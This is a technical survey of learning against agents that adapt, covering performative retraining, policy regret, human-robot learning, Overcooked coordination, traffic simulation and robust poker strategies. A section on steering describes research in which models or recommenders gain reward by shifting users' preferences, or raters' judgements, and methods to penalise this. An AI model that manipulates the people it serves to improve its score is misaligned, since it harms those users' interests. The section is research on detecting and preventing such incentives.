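A model's predictions influence only part of what people do. For example, how long people watch a video depends on its quality and on how prominently a site displays it, which depends on the site's predictions. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) examines which of these influences dominates after many rounds of retraining.

Let $q(x)$ be the quality of video $x$ and $f_k(x)$ the watch time that the current model predicts. If the average watch time is $\alpha q(x) + b f_k(x)$, retraining with squared error gives

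$$f_{k+1}(x) = \alpha q(x) + b f_k(x).$$

Suppose quality accounts for 10% of the outcome and the model's own prediction for 90%, so $\alpha = 0.1$ and $b = 0.9$. The effect of the first model shrinks by a tenth each round, and less than a tenth of it remains after 22 rounds. The predictions converge to quality, even though the model initially had nine times as much influence on the outcome as quality did.

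If $b$ is greater than 1, the predictions grow without limit. Hardt shows that *regularisation*, a penalty on large predictions normally used to prevent overfitting, can stop this. With a penalty of strength $\delta$, retraining converges whenever $|b| < 1 + \delta$, and the predictions settle at $\alpha q(x)/(1+\delta-b)$. Videos are then in the right order, but the predicted watch times may be far too high or low. That may be good enough for a site that only ranks videos, but a car that must decide whether more than two thirds of drivers will yield needs the actual rate.

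The model can even rank outcomes in the wrong order if it influences some more than others. Suppose video A has quality 1 and video B has quality 0.8, and the model's influence is 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and no penalty, the prediction settles at 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B, so the model ranks the worse video first.

Under the same assumptions, an engineer can measure the model's influence from three successive models. The coin's first three parameters were 0, 0.1 and 0.12. The second step is a fifth of the first, so $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The engineer can then calculate the optimal parameter directly instead of using the stable one. The method fails if the strength of the influence changes between rounds.

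These results assume unlimited data and a response that depends on the current model in a particular way. Hardt allows the response to drift over time, in which case the influence of the initial model still fades with retraining, but retraining may never converge. The results therefore suit a changing population of users better than a single opponent with a long memory, such as one who retaliates forever after a defection that may have happened hundreds of rounds ago.

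### Regret when the opponent reacts

External regret is misleading against such an opponent. In the earlier 100-round game, an ego agent that always defects against the unforgiving opponent earns 104, but it could have earned 300 by always cooperating. Its external regret is still zero, because no other fixed action would have earned more against the moves the opponent made.

*Policy regret* takes this into account. Let $\sigma_t$ be the opponent's policy in round $t$, and $\sigma_t^\pi$ the policy it would have followed if the ego agent had used $\pi$ from the start. The two measures are

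$$\text{external regret} = \max_\pi \sum_{t=1}^T \big[V(\pi,\sigma_t) - V(\pi_t,\sigma_t)\big],$$

$$\text{policy regret} = \max_\pi \sum_{t=1}^T \big[V(\pi,\sigma_t^\pi) - V(\pi_t,\sigma_t)\big].$$

The agent that always defects has a policy regret of 196. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that external regret describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to one sequence of actions while the player secretly plays another. An algorithm can lower its external regret by provoking the opponent into making every action equally bad.

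No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent that remembers only the learner's first action. Any learner with two possible actions must start with one of them with probability at least one half. If the learner starts with that action, the opponent imposes the maximum loss in every later round, and otherwise it imposes none. The learner's expected loss per round is then at least about half the maximum, however long it plays, while always taking the other action would have incurred no loss. This is a worst-case result, since a learner that started with the other action would incur no loss against the same opponent.

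Learning becomes possible if the opponent remembers only the last $m$ rounds. Arora and colleagues have the learner repeat each action for a batch of more than $m$ rounds and treat the average loss as a single observation. Actions from earlier batches affect only the first $m$ rounds of each batch. With a finite set of actions, policy regret over $T$ rounds grows in proportion to $T^{2/3}$, so regret per round approaches zero.

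Limiting the opponent's memory is not enough in games with many situations and steps. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, consider an opponent that chooses its policy for each episode based on the learner's current and past policies.

| Opponent | Policy regret over $T$ episodes |
|---|---|
| Unlimited memory | Grows in proportion to $T$ in the worst case |
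| Limited memory, but the response rule can change | Low regret can take exponentially many episodes |
| Limited memory and a fixed rule | The learner may have to try nearly every policy |
| Limited memory, a fixed rule and similar responses to similar policies | Grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ |

Even a small game can have too many policies to try. With two actions, four situations and five steps, there are $2^{20}$ deterministic policies, or more than a million. If the opponent can respond to each one in an unrelated way, a learner that tries one policy learns nothing about the opponent's response to the others. Requiring the opponent to respond similarly to similar policies rules out this case.

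*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the $\sqrt{T}$ result to games where the learner observes only part of the state, provided that its observations are informative enough and the opponent's response varies smoothly with the learner's policy. The algorithm keeps each policy for a stretch of episodes and ends the stretch early if the data contradict its model. Another version allows opponents that never completely forget the learner's old policies, as long as the influence of those policies fades quickly.

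These methods get their guarantees partly by keeping a policy in place until the opponent has adjusted to it. A car that changed its merging policy every night might never learn how drivers eventually respond to any one version. The theory also assumes that opponents respond to the policy itself, but people see only a car's behaviour and may need many encounters to notice a change.

Another difficulty is choosing what to compare the learner with. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) compares it only with constant actions, not with strategies that respond to the opponent. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) includes such strategies, such as *tit-for-tat*, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous action.

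In Liu and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players with low external regret end up defecting and earn 0.2 each per round, while two tit-for-tat players earn 0.6 each. Tit-for-tat still has high external regret, because defecting would have earned more in every round if the opponent had kept cooperating, but it has low regret under the new measure. They also prove that the measure can grow in proportion to the number of rounds unless the players' memories are limited. One of their algorithms can minimise it directly if opponents change their strategies slowly.

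### Detecting that an opponent has changed

When an ego agent can't easily predict how an opponent will respond, it can still watch for changes in the opponent's behavior. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (Mridul, Khan and colleagues, 2024) does this with a bank of possible opponent policies and a response trained in advance for each.

The error for each opponent action is $1-p$, where $p$ is the action's probability under the policy the ego agent currently assumes. Even an opponent who follows that policy produces some error, so the algorithm keeps a running total that decays at a rate based on the expected error. If the total passes a threshold, the algorithm switches to the policy in the bank that best explains the opponent's actions and uses the matching response. In a predator-prey game where opponents changed policy suddenly, the algorithm outperformed agents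 trained with the model-free algorithm PPO. It needs only the opponent's actions, whereas several earlier detectors rely on rewards or on the opponent keeping the same policy for many episodes.

The error measure can miss a change in policy. Suppose that, under the assumed policy, a driver yields 90% of the time. The expected error is then $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. If the driver starts yielding every time, the error falls to 0.1, so the change doesn't trigger the alarm. The method also has no prepared response to a policy outside the bank.

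Small changes take a long time to detect by any method. If the share of drivers who yield falls from 55% to 35%, the difference amounts to two standard errors after about 25 merges. A fall to 50% takes about 400 merges. A more sensitive alarm would detect changes sooner, but it would also go off more often by chance. Detecting a change shows that the old model is out of date, but not how people will respond to the next policy.

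### Modelling how people learn from a robot

A more ambitious approach is to model the adaptation itself. Somebody who first operates a robot arm by remote control may assume that it stops instantly, then learn from experience that it doesn't. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, treat the person's understanding of the robot as a quantity that changes with each new observation. If $m_t$ is that understanding at step $t$, their model has the form

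$$m_{t+1} = f(m_0,\, s_0,\dots,s_{t+1},\, b_0,\dots,b_t),$$

where $s$ is the situation and $b$ the person's action, as before. The understanding is hidden, so the program infers it from actions. It assumes that people act almost optimally given what they currently believe, and fits $f$ to recordings of people who are still learning. To make this practical, Tian and colleagues approximate the robot's movement with linear equations and the person's reward with a quadratic one.

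The robot then takes the person's understanding into account when it plans, so it can choose movements that teach the person as well as movements that help immediately. In a study with human participants and a robot arm, the method could help people become better operators.

This lets a fixed model predict adaptation, because the person's changing behaviour follows from a learning rule that stays the same. The rule still has to come from data, and a robot that plans to teach will give people experiences that the original recordings may not contain, so the coverage problem returns for the model of learning. Tian and colleagues also assume that people react to the current situation without anticipating the robot's actions. That assumption suits somebody who doesn't realise the robot is guiding them, but not an opponent trying to outwit it.

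### When changing people improves the score

Teaching an operator how an arm moves is usually welcome. The same ability to influence people can also reward an agent for changing them in ways they wouldn't want. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate a new model's loss after deployment into two parts. If $\phi$ is the old model and $R(\theta,\mathcal{D})$ is the loss of model $\theta$ on distribution $\mathcal{D}$, then

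$$R(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\theta)) = R(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\phi)) + \big[R(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\theta)) - R(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\phi))\big].$$

A developer can lower the first term by *learning* to predict people better as they are. Lowering the second requires *steering*, or changing people so that they are easier to predict. In the coin example, all of the improvement comes from steering, because replacing the stable model with the optimal one raises the loss on the old coin from 0.2344 to 0.2361, and the change in the coin then lowers it to 0.2333.

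Ordinary retraining doesn't directly reward a model for influencing its future data, because each model only has to fit data that already exist. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that another part of the training process can introduce this incentive. For example, a developer might train many learners, each only for immediate reward, and repeatedly copy those with the best results. A learner that happens to make its future inputs easier will score better over time, so the developer will tend to keep it.

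Krueger and colleagues tested for this with a task in which one action gives less reward now but improves the rewards available later. A learner that optimizes only immediate reward should never choose that action, but some did once the developer's selection process was in place. To counter this, they regularly moved learners between environments, so that a different learner benefited from any change. This removes much of the reward for causing shift, although a learner can still change its users by accident.

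A language model trained on people's ratings can gain by influencing the raters. The incentive is more obvious for a recommender system trained to maximise engagement over a long period, which can do better by shifting users' preferences towards content that is easy to supply. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed estimating these shifts before deployment. They used past interactions to train a model of users and how their preferences change, then used the model to predict the effect of a new recommender. They penalised the recommender for departing from preference shifts that the designer considers safe, such as those that would have happened without the system.

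In simulation, recommenders trained with this penalty avoided manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement. The designer has to decide which shifts are acceptable, and even shifts that happen without a recommender may be bad for the user. The estimates also depend on a model fitted to past recommendations, so the Lucas critique applies to them too if the new recommender differs greatly from the old ones.

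## Training models that hold under new policies

An engineer who expects the ego agent's policy to change can try to prepare the agent model for the change. The engineer can reweight the recordings, build in assumptions about the other agent, give the model the ego agent's plan or policy as an input, or train it on the situations that its own errors create. The engineer can also accept that any single model will be partly wrong and train the ego agent with many different partners.

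### Importance weighting

If the other agent's policy stays the same, an engineer can estimate the loss under a new policy $\pi_1$ from recordings made under $\pi_0$. Each recorded prediction gets a weight equal to the ratio of history probabilities derived earlier:

$$L_{\pi_1}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{h_t \sim d_{\pi_0},\; b_t \sim \sigma}\big[-w(h_t)\log\hat\sigma_\theta(b_t \mid h_t)\big], \qquad w(h_t) = \prod_{k=0}^{t-1}\frac{\pi_1(a_k \mid h_k)}{\pi_0(a_k \mid h_k)}.$$

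Fitting the model to the weighted data makes it more accurate on the histories that the new policy will reach and less accurate on others. This is useful if the model is too simple to fit every history.

The ratios multiply across steps, which can leave few usable recordings. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions by tossing a coin, and the new one always takes the first. The new policy is then twice as likely as the old one to take the first action at each step, so a ten-step recording that contains only that action has a weight of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. All other ten-step recordings have a weight of zero, so only about ten out of 10,000 can be used.

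Smaller policy changes waste less data. A common measure of how much data remains useful is the *effective sample size*, the number of recordings divided by the average squared weight.

| How often the new policy takes the first action | Effective sample size of 10,000 ten-step recordings |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10,000 |
| 60% | 6,756 |
| 75% | 1,074 |
| 90% | 71 |
| 100% | 10 |

Capping the largest weights makes the estimate steadier but pulls it back towards the old policy.

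Weighting cannot make up for missing coverage, because it only changes how much each existing recording counts. In the earlier example, close gaps were 40 times as common under the new policy as in the log. Each of the ten logged merges into such gaps gets a weight of 40, but the estimated yield rate is still based on ten drivers.

In principle, weighting can remove confounding. Suppose the safety driver merges in front of every attentive driver but only one inattentive driver in four. Counting each merge in front of an inattentive driver four times lowers the yield rate in the log from 0.76 to the correct 0.55. But the engineer has to know how likely the safety driver was to merge each time, and that depended on the other driver's face, which the car didn't record. A human driver can't log these probabilities, but a program that randomises its actions can record the ones it used.

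Weighting doesn't correct for adaptation, since the old recordings don't show how people will behave towards the new policy.

### Starting from competent behaviour

A model's assumptions matter more when recordings are sparse. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, assume that people usually act more like experts than at random. So they start training from the weights of a neural network that can already do the task well, instead of the usual random weights, and then use behaviour cloning to adjust the network to the recordings.

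Yang and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it in a dish. The researchers first trained a network by *self-play*, in which it plays with copies of itself, on about 1.5 million randomly generated kitchens. They then fitted this network, and another that started from random weights, to the same set of about 32,000 timesteps of play recorded from simulated people.

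The network that started from random weights never served a soup in any of five test kitchens when paired with a copy of itself. The network that started from self-play did serve soups, and its score came much closer to that of the simulated people. Their prediction losses were similar, at 1.60 for the random start and 1.70 for the self-play start (1.61 if only the last layer could change), so choosing the model with the lower loss would have selected the worse player. The simulated people waited about half the time, and the network with the random start achieved its low loss largely by predicting too much waiting.

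Yang and colleagues also trained ego agents to work with each model. When paired with the simulated person, the agents trained with the improved models scored highest in almost every test kitchen, though sometimes by only a small margin. Agents trained with the ordinary clone did worse than self-play agents, which had used no recordings.

The paper calls its models "vastly more data-efficient", but it compares the two starting points at only one amount of data, so it doesn't show how many recordings the prior saves. The simulated person also suited the prior unusually well, because in the main experiments it differed from an efficient but short-sighted cook only by pausing at random. Preliminary tests with two more error-prone simulated people gave similar results, but no real people took part.

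With enough data, a network can unlearn a starting assumption, but the assumption remains in situations missing from the recordings, where it may be wrong. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) gives an example from the same game. A person stands near a finished soup and the dishes, while another pot needs one more onion. The quickest plan is for the person to fetch the onion and the agent to serve the soup, but the person is about to pick up a dish. An agent that assumes its partner is optimal also goes to get a dish, so nobody fetches the onion.

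Assuming that other agents are competent is harmless in poker but can do damage in a kitchen or on a road, where agents have to coordinate. In a zero-sum game, an agent that plans for the best possible opponent can only gain from the opponent's mistakes. In one of Carroll and colleagues' small examples, such an agent expects a payoff of 3 and gets 7. In a game with shared payoffs, the agent may choose a plan that works only if its partner makes no mistakes. In their corresponding example, it expects 8 and gets 1.

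### Models that take the ego agent's policy as an input

A model can also take a description $z$ of what the ego agent will do as input and predict $\hat\sigma_\theta(b \mid h, z)$. If $z$ is a planned path, the model may treat the path as evidence about the other driver, as discussed earlier. The description can also cover the whole policy, including how often the car brakes when a driver refuses to yield, which could in principle let the model predict how other drivers adapt to that policy.

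To learn the effect of a plan, the model needs recordings in which the ego agent did different things after similar histories. Those choices must have been random or based on information that the model also receives. To learn the effect of a policy, the model needs recordings of several policies. In the earlier example, 80% of drivers yielded to a car known for merging steadily and 35% to a car known for hesitating. If the data cover only the hesitant car, $z$ never varies and the model cannot learn the effect of $z$. With data on both cars, the model can interpolate between two points to make a prediction for a car in between.

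Another 100,000 merges by the same two cars would make the estimates of the two rates more precise but would not add a third point. For this purpose, the size of the dataset is the number of policies tried, and each policy has to run long enough for people to get used to it. A company could assign different versions of its software to different towns at random. Giving the bolder version to the towns with the most patient drivers would bring back confounding. If the company ran all the versions in one town and people couldn't tell them apart, drivers would respond to the mixture, and the data would understate the effect of switching every car to a new version.

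Testing such a model is also difficult. *ReactDrive* (2026) presents a model that generates video of the surrounding traffic for a chosen ego manoeuvre. There were no recorded reactions to check against, so people compared pairs of generated videos, and they preferred ReactDrive's reactions in 96.0% of comparisons. This is good evidence that the reactions look plausible, but it doesn't show that they occur as often as they would in real traffic. Yielding and not yielding can both look plausible in a single clip, so a model could still do well if its drivers yielded 90% of the time and real drivers yielded 55% of the time.

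### Training on the model's own rollouts

Cloned traffic models drift in simulation because their errors compound. SMART, one such model, picks each road user's next half-second of movement from a list of 2,048 possibilities. DAgger would need an expert to label the situations SMART drifts into, but nobody can say what each recorded driver would have done from a slightly different position.

Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, use the recording itself in place of the expert. Their method, Closest Among Top-K (CAT-K), works as follows:

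1. An engineer trains the model by ordinary behaviour cloning.
2. The model simulates a recorded scene. At each step, the program lists the $K$ most probable movements for each road user and carries out the one that ends closest to the recorded position.
3. From each situation reached in this way, the model learns to choose whichever of all 2,048 movements ends closest to the next recorded position.
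4. The engineer repeats steps 2 and 3 with the updated model.

The method requires the simulation to stay fairly close to the recording. If the recorded car turned left and the simulated one went straight, the recording no longer shows a sensible next move for the simulated car. With $K = 1$, the simulation follows the model's most probable movement, even if that means going straight where the recorded car turned. With $K = 2{,}048$, it follows the recording, and the procedure amounts to ordinary cloning.

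Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of continuing to train one cloned model. The scores come from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a benchmark in which a model generates 32 possible eight-second futures for each scene. A high score means the recorded speeds, distances, collisions and other measures were probable under the generated futures.

| Further training | Realism score |
|---|---|
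| None | 0.7581 |
| More behaviour cloning | 0.7590 |
| Simulation with the most probable movement | 0.6361 |
| Simulation with a random choice from the top five | 0.6478 |
| CAT-K, $K = 5$ | 0.7423 |
| CAT-K, $K = 32$ | 0.7616 |
| CAT-K, $K = 64$ | 0.7602 |

Training the model on situations it had reached itself made it much worse when the simulation could diverge from the recording, because the recording then provided bad labels for those situations. The usefulness of on-policy data depends on the quality of their labels.

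On the benchmark's 2024 leaderboard, CAT-K raised a 7-million-parameter model's score from 0.7591 to 0.7702, ahead of a 102-million-parameter version at 0.7614. Part of the gain came from better settings. After a large search over settings, Zhang and colleagues got 0.7671 from behaviour cloning alone, which leaves about 0.003 for CAT-K. Training the ego car's policy with CAT-K also reduced collisions by 25.7%.

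Later methods optimise the benchmark score directly. Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, train first with CAT-K, then with reinforcement learning that rewards simulations for a high realism score. They then use CAT-K again to bring the model back towards the recordings. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, go straight from cloning to reinforcement learning. They generate several futures for a scene and reward each according to how much the group's score would fall without it. The benchmark's scoring has changed, so scores are comparable only within a row.

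| Scores reported by | Cloned model | With CAT-K | With the newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.7591 | 0.7702 | – |
| Pei and colleagues | 0.7814 | 0.7846 | 0.7858 |
| Ahmadi and colleagues | 0.7824 | 0.7856 | 0.7867 |

The newer methods improve on CAT-K by only about 0.001. Ahmadi and colleagues warn that scores may be levelling off because the metric is flawed, not because simulated traffic is nearly perfect. They also point out that rewarding a simulated car for matching its recorded path would encourage it to swerve back to that path in a dangerous situation, which may not be the right response.

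Other methods are meant to depend less on the recording. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) lets the simulation run unguided but still uses the recorded future as the correct answer. *Flow-ERD* (2026) trains the model on its own simulations, with an objective meant to keep the simulated behaviour varied as well as realistic.

These methods address drift in the simulated agents, but they don't show how people react to a new ego policy. In CAT-K's training and in the benchmark, the model drives every vehicle in the scene, including the one that recorded it, and the target is always what drivers did around the recording car. If that car always waited instead of merging, the fine-tuned model may produce eight seconds of realistic traffic and still mispredict how drivers respond to a merge.

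*ReactSim-Bench* (2026) tests models on scenes in which the ego car departs from the log. Learned models caused far fewer collisions and near misses than replayed traffic, so they react to some extent. But CAT-K, which was more realistic than the original SMART on the usual measures, was slightly worse at reacting. *AutoWorld* (2026) gives control of the ego car to a separate planner. With a rule-based planner, its simulated traffic collided with the ego car at a rate of 10.5%, compared with 34.5% for Nexus, an earlier model.

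Both tests are more relevant to a new policy than the leaderboard, but they measure whether simulated drivers avoid the ego car, not whether real drivers would have done the same. A model in which every driver always brakes would avoid many collisions but still give a planner wrong predictions for a merge.

### Training with a cloned person

Even a flawed model of people can be a useful training partner. Carroll and colleagues, who built the Overcooked environment, recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They split the games in half and trained a model to imitate the players in each half. One model was the ego agent's training partner, and the other stood in for a person in simulated tests. For comparison, they also trained agents by self-play and by population-based training, in which a group of agents practise with one another and copies of the best replace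 the worst.

Self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the stand-in for a person, because they had developed rigid habits. In one kitchen with two pots, they used only the top pot and waited there for soup while their partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they relied on traffic flowing in one direction and kept bumping into partners who came the other way. Agents trained with the clone used both pots and could either lead or follow.

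Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the clone beat both alternatives in three kitchens and roughly matched the better one in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, but smaller than in simulation. They suggest that real people learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around them, which the stand-in could not do. This adaptation reduced the harm from those agents' bad model of people. The agent trained with the clone could not plan to take advantage of such learning, because the clone never learned.

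In the two kitchens without a clear gain, the clone was a poor model of people. The clones sometimes got stuck repeating the same action, so Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made them move at random after three steps in one place. But when a planner used one clone as its model and played with the other, the pair still got stuck in loops and could do much worse than a planner given its partner's true policy. Reinforcement learning with the same kind of clone was less affected by the clone's flaws.

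The clone may have helped partly because it behaves more erratically than a self-play agent, which exposes the ego agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues couldn't rule this out, but they think it is unlikely to be the main reason, since population-based training was also supposed to provide variety and didn't help much. To correct the clone's errors, they suggest periodically recording people playing with the current agent and retraining the clone on those recordings, similar to DAgger.

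### Testing and widening the range of partners

An average score over ordinary games can hide failures that are rare in testing but will eventually occur among many users. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) borrows unit tests from software engineering. Each test puts the agent in a situation where the right action is obvious and checks whether the agent takes it in time. For example, a partner carrying soup may refuse to step aside, or a partner may have left the keyboard, so the agent has to take over.

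No agent trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. A hand-written planner scored 86% on tests of unusual situations and 95% on tests of unusual partners. Knott and colleagues tried several ways to improve the trained agents:

| Change to training | Effect on test scores | Effect on average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start games from situations in human recordings | Mostly higher | Unchanged or lower |
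| Use 20 clones instead of one | Higher | Higher |
| Use 20 theory-of-mind partners instead of one | Mostly unchanged or lower | Mostly unchanged or lower |

The 20 clones learned from the same recordings and differed only in their random starting weights. Such clones should disagree mainly where the data are sparse. They may have been useful because they gave the agent varied partners in the situations where any single clone was least reliable. The theory-of-mind partners had very different styles of play, and Knott and colleagues suspect that so much variety made the task too hard to learn. A larger network or longer training might have reversed the result.

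Training partners can be generated instead of built one by one. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a generative model on the play of many simulated agents, on 20 to 50 recordings of people, or on both, then samples new partners from it to train the ego agent. These partners can mix styles that appear separately in the data, but they are not guaranteed to include any style absent from it.

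*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) adds an adversary that searches the generative model for partners with whom the ego agent does badly. In a cooperative game, an adversary that isn't restricted to partners from the model can refuse to cooperate, and the ego agent learns nothing from this. The method achieved the best results on Overcooked at the time, including in tests with real people.

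In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) prevent such sabotage without human data by requiring every adversarial partner to be a best response to some possible teammate. This rules out a partner that stands in front of the dishes all day, but allows one that walks anticlockwise, since that is a sensible response to a teammate who does the same. With this rule, they found a partner that reduced a self-play agent's score from 240 to 4.6, because the agent's policy relied on everyone moving clockwise.

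To enforce the rule, each agent $i$ trains with a special partner, the *manipulator* $m_i$, which steers what the agent learns. But the agent will later have to play with other agents, whom it may never have met in training. Lauffer and colleagues therefore add *partner-play regularisation*, a small share of practice with those agents. If $U(\pi,\pi')$ is the agent's expected reward with a given partner, the agent maximises

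$$U(\pi_i,\pi_{m_i}) + \epsilon\sum_{j \ne i} U(\pi_i,\pi_j),$$

where $\epsilon$ is small enough to leave the manipulator as the main influence. This reduces the policy-induced shift between training and use, and it stops the manipulator from making an agent fail merely by keeping it away from its future partners.

In the simplest kitchen, agents trained by the full method to find different strategies scored 240 with copies of themselves and 240 with each other. Agents from an earlier method for producing varied agents also scored 240 with copies of themselves, but only 1.25 with other agents, because they blocked one another. These scores reflect the whole method, so they don't show how much the regularisation contributed. The regularisation also requires the future partners to be available during training. A developer can arrange that for a set of programs, but for people the nearest equivalent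 is to keep recording them with the current agent.

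## Planning cautiously with an uncertain model

Even with better training, a model of another agent will be wrong in some situations, and a planner that trusts it fully can lose heavily in them. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling measured such losses in two-player limit Texas hold'em. They watched seven poker programs play, fitted a model to each, and computed a best response to each model in a simplified version of the game. They scored the results in millibets (thousandths of a bet) per hand, a scale on which a player who always folds loses 750.

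Each response beat its intended opponent but generally lost to the others. The response to PsOpti4 won 137 millibets per hand against it and lost to every other program in the test. A60, a very weak program, lost 2,170 per hand to its own response, yet it beat the other six responses. An approximate equilibrium strategy lost to none of the seven programs, but it won only 93 per hand from A60.

### Restricted Nash response

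Johanson and colleagues looked for a compromise between these two kinds of strategy. Suppose a player has a good model of an old poker program and suspects that its designer has since changed about a quarter of its play. The player can plan for an opponent that follows the model with probability $p = 0.75$ on each hand and otherwise plays however it likes, including in the most damaging way. The ego agent's equilibrium strategy in this modified game is a *restricted Nash response*. If $\hat\sigma$ is the agent model, it is the policy that achieves

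$$\max_\pi\Big[p\,V(\pi,\hat\sigma) + (1-p)\min_\sigma V(\pi,\sigma)\Big].$$

With $p = 0$ this is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and with $p = 1$ it is a best response to the model.

Rock-paper-scissors shows the effect of $p$. Suppose the model predicts that the opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1.

| Value of $p$ | Restricted Nash response | Average gain against the model | Exploitability |
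|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each action a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

A simpler compromise is to toss a biased coin before each game and play either the best response or the equilibrium strategy. To gain 0.17 this way, the player must choose the best response two thirds of the time, which makes the mixture exploitable for 0.67. The restricted Nash response gains the same amount but is half as exploitable, because it uses rock to guard against scissors.

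No strategy with the same or lower exploitability can gain more against the model, since it would then have scored higher in the formula. The formula also limits the risk. An equilibrium strategy scores at least the value of the game $V^*$, so the chosen policy must do so too, and rearranging gives

$$V^* - \min_\sigma V(\pi,\sigma) \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\big[V(\pi,\hat\sigma) - V^*\big].$$

Exploitability can't exceed the gain against the model at $p = 0.5$, but it can be up to nine times that gain at $p = 0.9$. The gain is also only a prediction, and may not be achieved against the real opponent.

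### Three failures with a fitted model

Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, tested the method with models fitted to limited data. Their opponent was similar to Orange, a poker program that plays slightly too aggressively, and they gave it the same name. They simplified hold'em by merging similar hands, which reduced about $9 \times 10^{17}$ game states to $6 \times 10^9$. In this simplified game, even a perfect counter-strategy could win only 28 millibets per game from their opponent.

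The model recorded how often Orange took each action in each *information set*, a situation as one player sees it, without the opponent's cards. Where it had no observations, it predicted that Orange would call. The record of every game included both players' cards.

As $p$ increased, the method's responses won more against the model but eventually less against Orange itself, even with a million recorded games. This overfitting resembles the optimiser's curse described earlier. With fewer than 100,000 games, raising $p$ made the responses more exploitable and less profitable, and they could do worse than an equilibrium strategy that used no data.

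The source of the data also mattered. Johanson and Bowling got a useful model from a million games between Orange and Probe, but a million games of Orange against itself were useless for this method. Probe is a program that never folds, and calls or raises with equal probability.

### Why the games against Probe were more useful

Self-play data are accurate for the situations that Orange usually reaches. But a counter-strategy bets and raises where Orange wouldn't, so it reaches situations where the model has only its default assumption.

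That assumption also steers the planner toward unrecorded situations. An opponent that always calls never folds to a strong hand and never raises, so the plan with the highest predicted winnings is to reach those situations and bet good hands heavily. The real Orange can fold its weak hands there and raise with its strong ones. More self-play would add little data about these situations, since Orange would keep avoiding them.

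Probe never folds, and it varies its calls and raises, so it takes Orange through every betting sequence that Orange is willing to continue. The recordings therefore include Orange's replies to many moves that a sensible player would seldom make, which brings the recordings closer to unilateral coverage.

This works because Orange is a fixed program whose choices depend only on its own information set. Replacing Probe with a different opponent therefore causes only covariate shift. A person would soon notice that Probe never folds and would stop bluffing. A model fitted to those games would then underestimate how often the person bluffs against a normal player.

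### Data biased response

A single value of $p$ treats the model as equally reliable everywhere, although the first betting decision comes up in every game and some later situations almost never do. Johanson and Bowling's *data biased response* sets the confidence separately for each information set $I$. The modified opponent plays

$$\sigma(b \mid I) = c(I)\,\hat\sigma(b \mid I) + \big(1-c(I)\big)\,\sigma'(b \mid I),$$

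where $c(I)$ is the confidence and $\sigma'$ can be any policy, including the worst for the ego agent. The confidence depends on $n$, the number of times the researchers saw the opponent act in that information set. If $n = 0$, the confidence is zero and the planner prepares for a worst-case opponent there, so the model no longer needs a default action.

They tried four rules, each multiplied by a maximum confidence $P_{\max}$. The table uses $P_{\max} = 1$.

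| Observations $n$ | Full confidence after 1 | Full confidence after 10 | Linear up to 10 | $n/(1+n)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |

Suppose Orange has folded in two of three observations. Under the linear rule, the planner prepares for any folding probability between $0.3 \times \tfrac23 = 0.2$ and $0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9$. The curved rule $n/(1+n)$ narrows this range to between 0.5 and 0.75.

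The rule that relies on a single observation still overfitted, because the default action was not the only problem and frequencies from a few observations were also misleading. The other three rules did not overfit, even at $P_{\max} = 1$. With the linear rule, responses built from 100 or 1,000 recorded games gained very little, but they were only marginally more exploitable as long as $P_{\max}$ was below 1. Self-play data also became useful, although data from Probe still gave better results.

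The curved rule has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose that, before seeing any data, the ego agent has an expectation $g$ about the opponent's action probabilities that counts as much as $s$ observations. If the observed frequencies are $f$, its updated expectation is

$$\frac{n}{s+n}\,f + \frac{s}{s+n}\,g.$$

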